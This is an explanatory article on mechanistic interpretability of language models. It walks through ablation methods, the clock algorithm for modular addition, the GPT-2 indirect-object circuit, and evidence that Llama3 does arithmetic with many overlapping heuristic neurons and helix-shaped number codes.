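# Heuristic neurons, shifting circuits and self-repair as evidence against clean task algorithms in language models

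## Circuits, ablation and what a clean algorithm would look like

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations of its internal parts. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison suggests that a given task, such as adding two numbers or choosing the name that ends a sentence, has source code to recover and that this code is short.

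Three groups of findings are evidence against that expectation in language models. Models seem to do arithmetic and some other tasks using many overlapping rules of thumb. The parts that researchers identify for a task change when they reword the prompt. When researchers remove a part, other parts often make up for some of the loss. Judging these findings takes some knowledge of how a language model works, how researchers decide that a part matters, and what the successful cases looked like.

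### A running sum and the parts that add to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. It starts by looking up a vector for each input token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Then come the layers. Each layer holds several attention heads followed by one MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each of these components takes the current vector as input and adds its own output back in. After layer L, the vector at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

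h(L) = token vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones by comparing the current token's "query" vector with each candidate's "key" vector. It then adds a weighted mixture of "value" vectors from those positions to the current one. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can study them one at a time.

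An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (often one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. So a neuron has an input pattern, which sets how strongly it fires, and a fixed output vector, which it adds to the residual stream scaled by its activation.

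At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is also a sum. (Transformers also rescale the vector at several points, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a fixed input this is close to a common scaling factor.) A researcher can therefore multiply one head's output by the unembedding alone to see how much that head added to the logits for "Mary" and "John". This is the head's direct effect, which excludes any effect it has by changing the input of later components.

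### Removing a part and measuring the damage

A large direct effect suggests that a part matters, but the usual test is ablation, which means replacing the part's activation with something uninformative and observing how the output changes. There are several possible replacements, and they give different results.

In an invented example, a model is given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 4.0. Head A contributes 2.0 of this difference, head B 1.0 and an MLP block 1.0, and changing one of these parts does not affect the others. On similar prompts with other names, head A contributes 0.5 on average, and on one of them it contributes −0.5.

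| What happens to head A | Its contribution | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Zero ablation: set its output to zero | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mean ablation: use its average over other prompts | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Resample ablation: use its value from one other prompt | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation is the simplest, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later parts may rely on the head's usual average output, and setting it to zero can put the model in a state it never otherwise enters. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference prompts, such as which name is involved, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Resample ablation also gives the later layers a realistic value, but a single draw is not very informative, so researchers average the effects of many. In the purely additive example above, that average would equal the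 mean-ablation result. Real networks have nonlinear later layers, so the two results can differ, which is why *The Hydra Effect* (2023) emphasizes the difference between inserting an average activation and averaging the effects of many activations.

Activation patching generalizes the resample idea. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single MLP block, with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block carries information about the landmark. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so the test does not pick out the parts that handle those.

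The direction of the copying also matters. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean one shows which parts the behaviour needs, while copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted one shows which parts are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using the example of a part C that works if either A or B works. Corrupting only one of A and B changes nothing, because the other still does the job. A researcher who corrupted them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

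A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on one task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compute its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains. Suppose the circuit in the example consists of heads A and B, and mean ablation leaves the MLP block contributing 0.4. The remaining difference is then 3.4, and faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%.

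The choice of ablation affects which parts belong in the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. Zero ablation and resample ablation give different circuits for this model, each correct for a slightly different task. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

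### Addition on a clock face

The best-known success of this approach involves a network far smaller than any working language model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and began to answer the unseen ones correctly only after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

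The method it ended up with resembles reading a clock, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later named it the Clock algorithm. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and checks which answer fits the total. In detail, it represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs according to the school identities

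cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

and the last matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a clock face, with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30°, so adding 10 and 3 means adding 300° and 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 scores cos(0°) = 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

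On a single clock with 113 hours, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five clocks that run at different speeds (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in w = 2πk/113). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

A range of checks made the case persuasive. Of the 512 neurons, 433 follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single clock speed, which accounts for more than 85% of their variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 with their formulas, the network's error, already tiny, rose by 3%. When they deleted every part of the output outside the five speeds, the error fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in neuron space that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Beckmann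 and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this kind of change, from a store of memorised facts to a compact circuit that connects them, as the mark of principled understanding in a model, though they expect it to coexist with cruder heuristics.

Networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues trained a similar network without learned attention, it settled on a different method, which they called the Pizza. This method averages the two input points on the circle instead of adding their angles, as the Clock does, so its scores carry an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. When the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, that factor falls to zero and the method fails. The network compensates by running the method on several circles in parallel. With one circle left in place it answered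 32.8% of sums correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza as variants of one more abstract procedure.

Earlier analyses of a network that multiplies modulo 113 found a dense set of frequencies, which suggested that the network had no neat method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the frequencies looked dense because those analyses used the mathematical transform suited to addition. Using the transform suited to multiplication, the paper found that the network converts products into sums and uses a clock again. An analyst who finds no clean algorithm may therefore have looked in the wrong coordinates. For the same reason, whether large language models add with clocks is still an open question.

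### Finding "Mary" in GPT-2 small

Nanda and colleagues built their network for one task, whereas a language model learns thousands at once from ordinary text. The standard test case in language models is indirect object identification, the task in the John-and-Mary sentence above. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

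A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names, cross out any that appears twice, and say the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that fit these steps by working backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's output at a time, along chosen paths, with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people.

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and add a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. Two *induction heads*, fed by *previous token heads*, produce much the same signal by another route.
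- *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and use it to lower the attention that the next group pays to "John".
- *Name mover heads* attend to whichever name remains and copy it to the output, raising the logit of "Mary".

Two other heads lower the model's preference for the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Including these and a set of backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Keeping only those heads, each at its proper position, left a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, a faithfulness of 87%.

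Wang and colleagues also confirmed a prediction of this account. If the model identifies "John" by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should lead to more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices to 23%, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead.

The 87% figure deserves more suspicion. Miller and colleagues repeated the test but cut individual connections, which arguably matches the proposed circuit better than ablating whole heads, as Wang and colleagues had done. The median score rose well above 100%. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and sentences that begin "John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "Mary and John".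 A circuit can therefore match the model on average but overshoot or fall short on many individual prompts.

The 26 heads also don't fully explain the behaviour, because the three-step account leaves out whatever the MLP blocks contribute. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running while testing the heads. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour.

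### Two things to look for

Researchers who take models apart have two different targets, and the same evidence can hurt one and spare the other.

One target is the building block, a mechanism that does the same job in many tasks. The standard example is the induction head. If a text contains "Mr D urs ley" (the name split into tokens) and later "Mr D", the head attends to the token that followed "D" earlier and raises the logit of "urs". It also does this on strings of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on subject matter. In the John-and-Mary circuit, induction heads unexpectedly marked the position of a repeated name, which suggests that a building block can perform the same operation for a different purpose.

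The other target is the behaviour-specific circuit, which is the full set of parts behind one behaviour, such as indirect object identification, whether or not those parts also do something elsewhere. Researchers usually define the behaviour by a set of prompts. Barez and colleagues distinguish this from newer work that traces the model's computation on a single prompt, where the resulting circuit may not hold for other prompts.

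In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) raise a worry about the second target. If a model handled every task in its own way, having a circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than having the model itself. Their own result was more encouraging: in the larger GPT-2 medium, 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same for the John-and-Mary task and for questions about the colours of objects on a table. But some pairs of tasks share much less, and they point to a published circuit for comparing numbers that has essentially nothing in common with the John-and-Mary circuit.

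### What "clean" requires

A clean task algorithm must meet stricter conditions than a faithful circuit. The model must use a single procedure, the procedure must be compact, it must be the same for all inputs of the task, and an identifiable part of the model must carry out each step. A model can meet some of these four conditions and fail others.

A clean algorithm needs a short description, but it can use many parts if the description covers them. The number of parts is the obvious measure of compactness, and the circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does poorly on it: 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on the task, and matching the full model took 189. But counting parts is an unreliable test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes the smallest circuit that works from one that breaks when any single part is removed. The second kind may still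 work when several parts are removed together, so it may not be the smallest. A high count also doesn't rule out a short description. The modular-addition network uses most of its neurons, yet one formula with five frequencies describes 433 of them.

A clean algorithm must use the same components for every input. Nanda and colleagues could check their network on every possible pair of input numbers. Nobody can check every English sentence, so claims about a language task always rest on a sample of prompts. Miller and colleagues found variation within a single task, which suggests that results from such a sample may not hold for other prompts.

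The steps must also be separable. If one group of heads encodes where the repeated name is and a later group uses that information, then replacing it with a wrong position should change the later group's output in a predictable way. The John-and-Mary circuit does well on this test. Wang and colleagues gave the duplicate token and induction heads outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different, and the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect, so the information passed on is about position, and the next step depends on it.

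Finally, removing a step must make the model worse at the task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this in a model designed for this kind of study. Keeping only eleven neurons preserved 95% of the probability of the expected next word, while setting those eleven to zero left 20%. *MechRL* (2026) adds a control, which is that a random set of connections of the same size should fail to reproduce the behaviour. If it doesn't fail, the result reflects how many parts the researcher kept rather than which ones. The clocks pass the removal test, since deleting any one of the five speeds raises the error sharply. GPT-2 small is harder to score because other heads take over when the name movers are removed. A small loss after an ablation can then mean either that the removed part did little or that other parts compensated for it.

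## How arithmetic neurons combine simple rules into an answer

The clock network learned only modular addition, but in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied models that had picked up arithmetic from ordinary text: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older, weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of simple rules that each make some answers slightly more likely, rather than following a general procedure or recalling a stored table of sums.

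Their running example is the prompt "226 - 68 =", and their most detailed work is on Llama3-8B. That model has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so the prompt is four tokens long and the model has to produce "158" as one token. It has to do this in one forward pass, which is a single run through its layers from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token.

### Finding where the answer appears

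Nikankin and colleagues began with activation patching. For each prompt they drew a second one at random with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the activation of one component at one position from the second run into the first. If the component matters, the probability of 158 should fall and that of 38 should rise. They averaged the two relative changes, where P is a probability before patching and P* the same probability afterwards:

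effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

For instance, if patching raised the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowered that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the two terms would be 1 and 0.5, and the effect would be their average, 0.75.

Few attention heads had a large effect, and those that did mostly copy information from other tokens. Three heads are used for all four arithmetic operators. At the "=" sign, a head in layer 2 attends to the operator, one in layer 15 to the second number and one in layer 16 to the first. Each copies information about that one token only, since blocking all earlier movement of information into the token's position made no difference. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads, and multiplication needed 20.

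The MLP blocks mattered more. The first block works on each number separately and adds numerical features to it. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The middle and late blocks have their effect at the "=" sign, after the attention heads have moved the two numbers there.

Together these components reached an average faithfulness of 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. This score can be high even when the model answers incorrectly, because Nikankin and colleagues computed it from the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, not from the share of correct answers. Suppose that with only the circuit running, the correct answer, 158, has a logit of 24 and a wrong answer has 25, so the model gives the wrong answer. The ratio is 24/25 = 0.96, and if ablating every component would leave a ratio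 of 0.5, faithfulness is still (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92.

To see where the answer first appears, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the residual stream at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 on. This fits with the location of the head that fetches the first number, which is also in layer 16. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained similar probes and found that accuracy on Llama-3-8B first passed 50% at layer 19. So the answer seems to build up over several layers.

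### What single neurons respond to

A block's output is a sum over its neurons, which allowed Nikankin and colleagues to go one level further down:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Llama3-8B has about 14,000 neurons per layer. Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time and ranked them by average effect. They found that the top 200 in each of the 16 later layers, about 1.5% of each layer and 3,200 neurons in all, were enough for high faithfulness. The lists for two different operators had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.54 (roughly 70% of neurons in common, for lists of equal length), so the researchers analysed each operator separately.

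The researchers plotted each of these neurons' activation against the two numbers in the prompt. Many of the plots show a pattern that a person can name. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226 - 68 =". The researchers also multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which number tokens' logits it raises. These tokens often match the pattern that activates the neuron. One subtraction neuron in layer 30 fires when the two numbers are equal, and it raises the logit of "0" the most.

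Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to both numbers and raises the logits of fitting answers. An indirect heuristic responds to just one of the numbers, and its output vector usually doesn't favour sensible answers. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 fires when the numbers are small, yet the tokens it raises most include 922, 169 and 322. Neurons in later layers probably use its output as input. If so, "unordered" fairly describes the final step, where neuron outputs are added up, but it fits the whole computation less well because some rules have to run before others.

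They sorted the patterns into five types of rule:

- *Range*: a number in the prompt, or the result, lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- *Modulo*: a number or the result leaves a given remainder, such as 0 after division by 8.
- *Pattern*: the digits fit a template, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- *Identical operands*: the two numbers are equal.
- *Multi-result*: the neuron raises a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type occurs only in division.

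Some modulo neurons seem strange to humans. For example, one multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, and its top answers include 585, 936 and 546.

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. For example, 4,216 subtractions satisfy the rule "the result is between 150 and 180" when the numbers run from 0 to 300 and negative results are excluded. For each neuron, the procedure lists the 4,216 subtractions that activate it most and computes the share that satisfy the rule. For a direct heuristic, it first multiplies the activation by the logit the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. The neuron counts as implementing the rule if the share is at least 0.6, which here means at least 2,530 subtractions. A neuron can match several rules, and for each operator, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one.

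A score of 0.6 is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.09 on the 150-to-180 rule, because 9% of the possible subtractions satisfy it, but about 0.5 on the rule "the result is even", which is close to the threshold. The procedure also tries hundreds of rules on every neuron, so each neuron has many chances to match one. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to calibrate against and chose 0.6 by estimating false matches and misses by hand. The 91% is therefore better evidence that most of these neurons have some recognisable numerical preference than that each one implements its rule cleanly.

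The account also doesn't explain how neurons get information about the result. When Naganna and colleagues applied the same classification to addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, 1,813 labels concerned the result and 491 concerned the input numbers. But a neuron that fires when the result lies between 150 and 180 must already have information about that result. For a wide interval, the neuron could get it by weighing the first number positively and the second negatively. A rule about remainders requires more from how the model encodes numbers, which accounts based on waves or helices try to explain.

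### How weak rules can single out 158

This example is invented, but its rules are of the types Nikankin and colleagues found. Suppose four groups of neurons fire on "226 - 68 =", and each adds 1 to the logit of every answer that satisfies its rule.

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
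| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule alone leaves many possible answers. Half of all numbers are even, and 31 lie between 150 and 180. But 158 is the only number below 1,000 that satisfies all four rules, so it becomes the answer.

Its lead is small, though, because sixteen other numbers satisfy three of the rules. If the tens-digit neurons fail to fire, 158, 168 and 178 tie for the highest score, and any small disturbance determines which one the model outputs. A model with more overlapping rules could usually lose one without changing its answer, and the ablation results suggest that Llama3-8B works roughly this way.

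The clocks in the modular-addition network also add up several weak preferences, so adding alone doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. But one formula describes all five clocks, and nobody has written down a comparable formula that produces the thousands of rules in Llama3-8B. The bag of heuristics therefore fails the compactness condition for a clean algorithm set out earlier. It also fails the uniformity condition, because different prompts use different rules.

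### Removing the rules

If the neurons matter because of their rules, removing all the neurons for one rule should lower accuracy mainly on prompts that satisfy that rule. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took, for each rule, 100 correctly answered prompts that satisfied it and 100 that didn't, set the rule's neurons to zero, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts that satisfied the rule, and usually fell less on the others.

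The model still answered about two thirds of the affected prompts correctly. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't fire on every prompt their rule covers, so they contributed little on the prompts they miss. Every prompt also satisfies several rules, so the remaining ones can still produce the answer. The bag-of-heuristics account predicts the second effect, but a moderate drop in accuracy would also be compatible with an undiscovered separate mechanism that does much of the computation.

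Their other ablation experiment addresses that worry. They took a single prompt, worked out which rules it satisfies, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons matched to rules the prompt doesn't satisfy. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the neurons for the satisfied rules, in both Llama3-8B and the larger Llama3-70B. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers could predict which removals would hurt accuracy more from the rules alone, without measuring what each neuron did on that prompt. The control also partly answers the usual objection that zero ablation puts the model into an unnatural state, since both sets of removals did so to a similar degree.

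### Mistakes, and how the rules form in training

Llama3-8B gets 97% of these additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the mistakes happen because too few rules apply to the prompt or because the rules that apply support the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 correctly answered prompts with 50 incorrectly answered ones. The incorrectly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. Total support for the right answer was slightly greater on the correctly answered prompts, which favours the second. But the difference was small, and saying that the right answer had too little support is close to repeating that the model got it wrong, so the comparison leaves open why the model fails on particular prompts.

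A language model might start with one method and later replace it, as the modular-addition network did when it moved from memorised pairs to clocks. Nikankin and colleagues studied how the rules developed in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They examined snapshots every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

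The final set of heuristic neurons accumulated gradually instead of replacing an earlier mechanism. In the intermediate snapshots, neurons that remained in the final set made up an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution, and the others gradually lost importance. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every snapshot, which makes a rival mechanism unlikely at any stage.

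However, Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it gets only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0. The snapshots therefore show how a model that mostly fails at arithmetic learned to solve the problems it gets right. A model that went on to master arithmetic might change its method along the way, and this experiment could not have detected that.

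### Rules that people defined

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise and that the model may use different categories. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative in *Modular Arithmetic*. They suspect that many heuristic neurons are parts of a more orderly system, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. A neuron that fires for results from 200 to 290 could be tracking the hundreds digit, and one that tracks remainders after division by 5 could be tracking the units digit.

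To test this, they looked for neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one place, such as the units, and copied the activations of a whole group from one sum into another. In their example, the model adds 347 and 231, which should give 578. If the units group handles only the units, copying in its activations from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the top answer changed to exactly this kind of mixture in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When the copied units should have produced a carry, the tens digit mostly did not change, so carrying seems to happen somewhere else.

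These results suggest more organisation than the word "bag" implies, but they don't amount to a compact algorithm, since about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups. Some of the rules also don't reduce to digits. Nikankin and colleagues list a subtraction neuron for multiples of 8, which favours 192, 384 and 288, and a single digit isn't enough to identify a multiple of 8. When Baeumel and colleagues inspected the leading neurons of each group, they found range rules in the hundreds group and an odd-or-even rule in the units group, but they describe this check as small and exploratory.

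Another limitation is that Nikankin and colleagues built their circuits only from prompts that the model answered correctly. This common practice keeps out components that merely add noise, but the circuits then describe only how the model reaches correct answers. This filter excludes few additions or subtractions for Llama3-8B, but it excludes nearly all subtractions for Pythia-6.9B, and the few that remain may be unusual.

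### One token and one forward pass

The methods that people learn at school depend on splitting numbers into digits, but Llama 3 processes 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues say that models which read and write one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions. Baeumel and colleagues explain that this is because such a model only has to produce "5" to begin answering 347 + 231, leaving the 7 and the 8 for later forward passes. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of this kind, they found no neurons sensitive to the units column when the model was predicting the hundreds digit.

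Writing an answer digit by digit is difficult because the first digit may depend on a carry that starts in the last column. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models of various sizes look only one column ahead for a carry, whether or not they split numbers into digits. That isn't enough for 445 + 555, because the tens column adds up to 9 and whether the answer begins with 9 or 10 therefore depends on the units column.

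Other work on digit-by-digit arithmetic has found quantities that look more like steps in an algorithm. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. As the model wrote each digit, its activations tracked a continuous value for the amount arriving from the columns to the right. A value of 1.51, for instance, means a carry of 1. Mistakes clustered where this value was close to a whole number, because a little noise could then make the carry wrong. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication that forms an explicit carry when the answer's digits have spaces between them. The paper describes this as compatible with the bag of heuristics, since the large models' training data never forced them to carry systematically.

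Nikankin and colleagues concluded that making language models better at mathematics may take fundamental changes to training and architecture, rather than adjustments to the activations of a finished model. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, came to a similar view by studying models' answers rather than their internals. They asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model that didn't run code. Two mistakes, misaligning the digits of the two numbers and mishandling a carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10, accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5.

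Results in mathematics beyond arithmetic were very different. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

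These achievements don't contradict the findings about "226 - 68 =". As Bie and colleagues point out, Nikankin and colleagues studied only answers that a model computes in a single forward pass. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps, using a new pass for each token that can draw on the earlier ones. It can therefore work through a procedure in writing even if it computes every step with rough rules. The prediction is at least half right, since training models to work this way is also a change to training. But a model evidently doesn't need a clean algorithm for subtraction in its neurons to be good at mathematics.

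## Whether the arithmetic rules are readings of one number code

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the neurons of Llama3-8B one at a time, which could have affected what they found. Each neuron responds to a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, so its plot shows only one projection of those values. A coiled spring casts a round shadow in one direction and a wavy one in another, and someone who saw only the shadows might think they came from two objects. Similarly, if a model encodes all numbers in one orderly pattern, thousands of neurons that respond to different aspects of that pattern could look like thousands of unrelated rules.

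Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a pattern and a method of adding that uses it. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of their detailed evidence comes from GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of these sums right. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% right, but its neurons are harder to analyse.

### Numbers on a helix

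Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on single numbers and examined the residual stream after the first layer. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Strong waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and the numbers up to 99 also lay almost in a straight line along one direction. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100, which was strong too and suits a number system that counts in tens. Their description of a number a therefore has nine coordinates:

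a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, as in the modular-addition network. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use that name for four circles combined with one line. For example, 8 and 58 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, at opposite points on the circle with period 100, and 50 units apart on the line.

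A close fit wouldn't prove that the model uses the helix, so they tested it by patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix version of the right one. The score is the resulting rise in the right answer's logit. For comparison, they also patched in the real activation, a polynomial with nine terms, and a plain statistical baseline (principal component analysis, or PCA) that keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives the score of the real activation at its best layer, and the best score of each other method as a percentage of that:

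| Task | Real activation | PCA | Helix | Circles without the line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the real activation, clearly more than the baseline. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

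Among the other tasks, the helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, and on division it only ties with the polynomial. GPT-J's representation of numbers must therefore contain something that some tasks need and the helix omits. This matters for the dispute because Nikankin and colleagues found their rules in all four operators, while the case for the helix is strong only for addition and subtraction.

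### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm, in four steps:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention heads.
4. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into logits for the answer.

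The copying step has good support. Patching 20 of the 448 heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for a and b, five carry the helix for a + b to the output, and four do some of both. In some layers, the nine coordinates of a + b at the last token reproduced the model's behaviour better than 27 PCA directions did.

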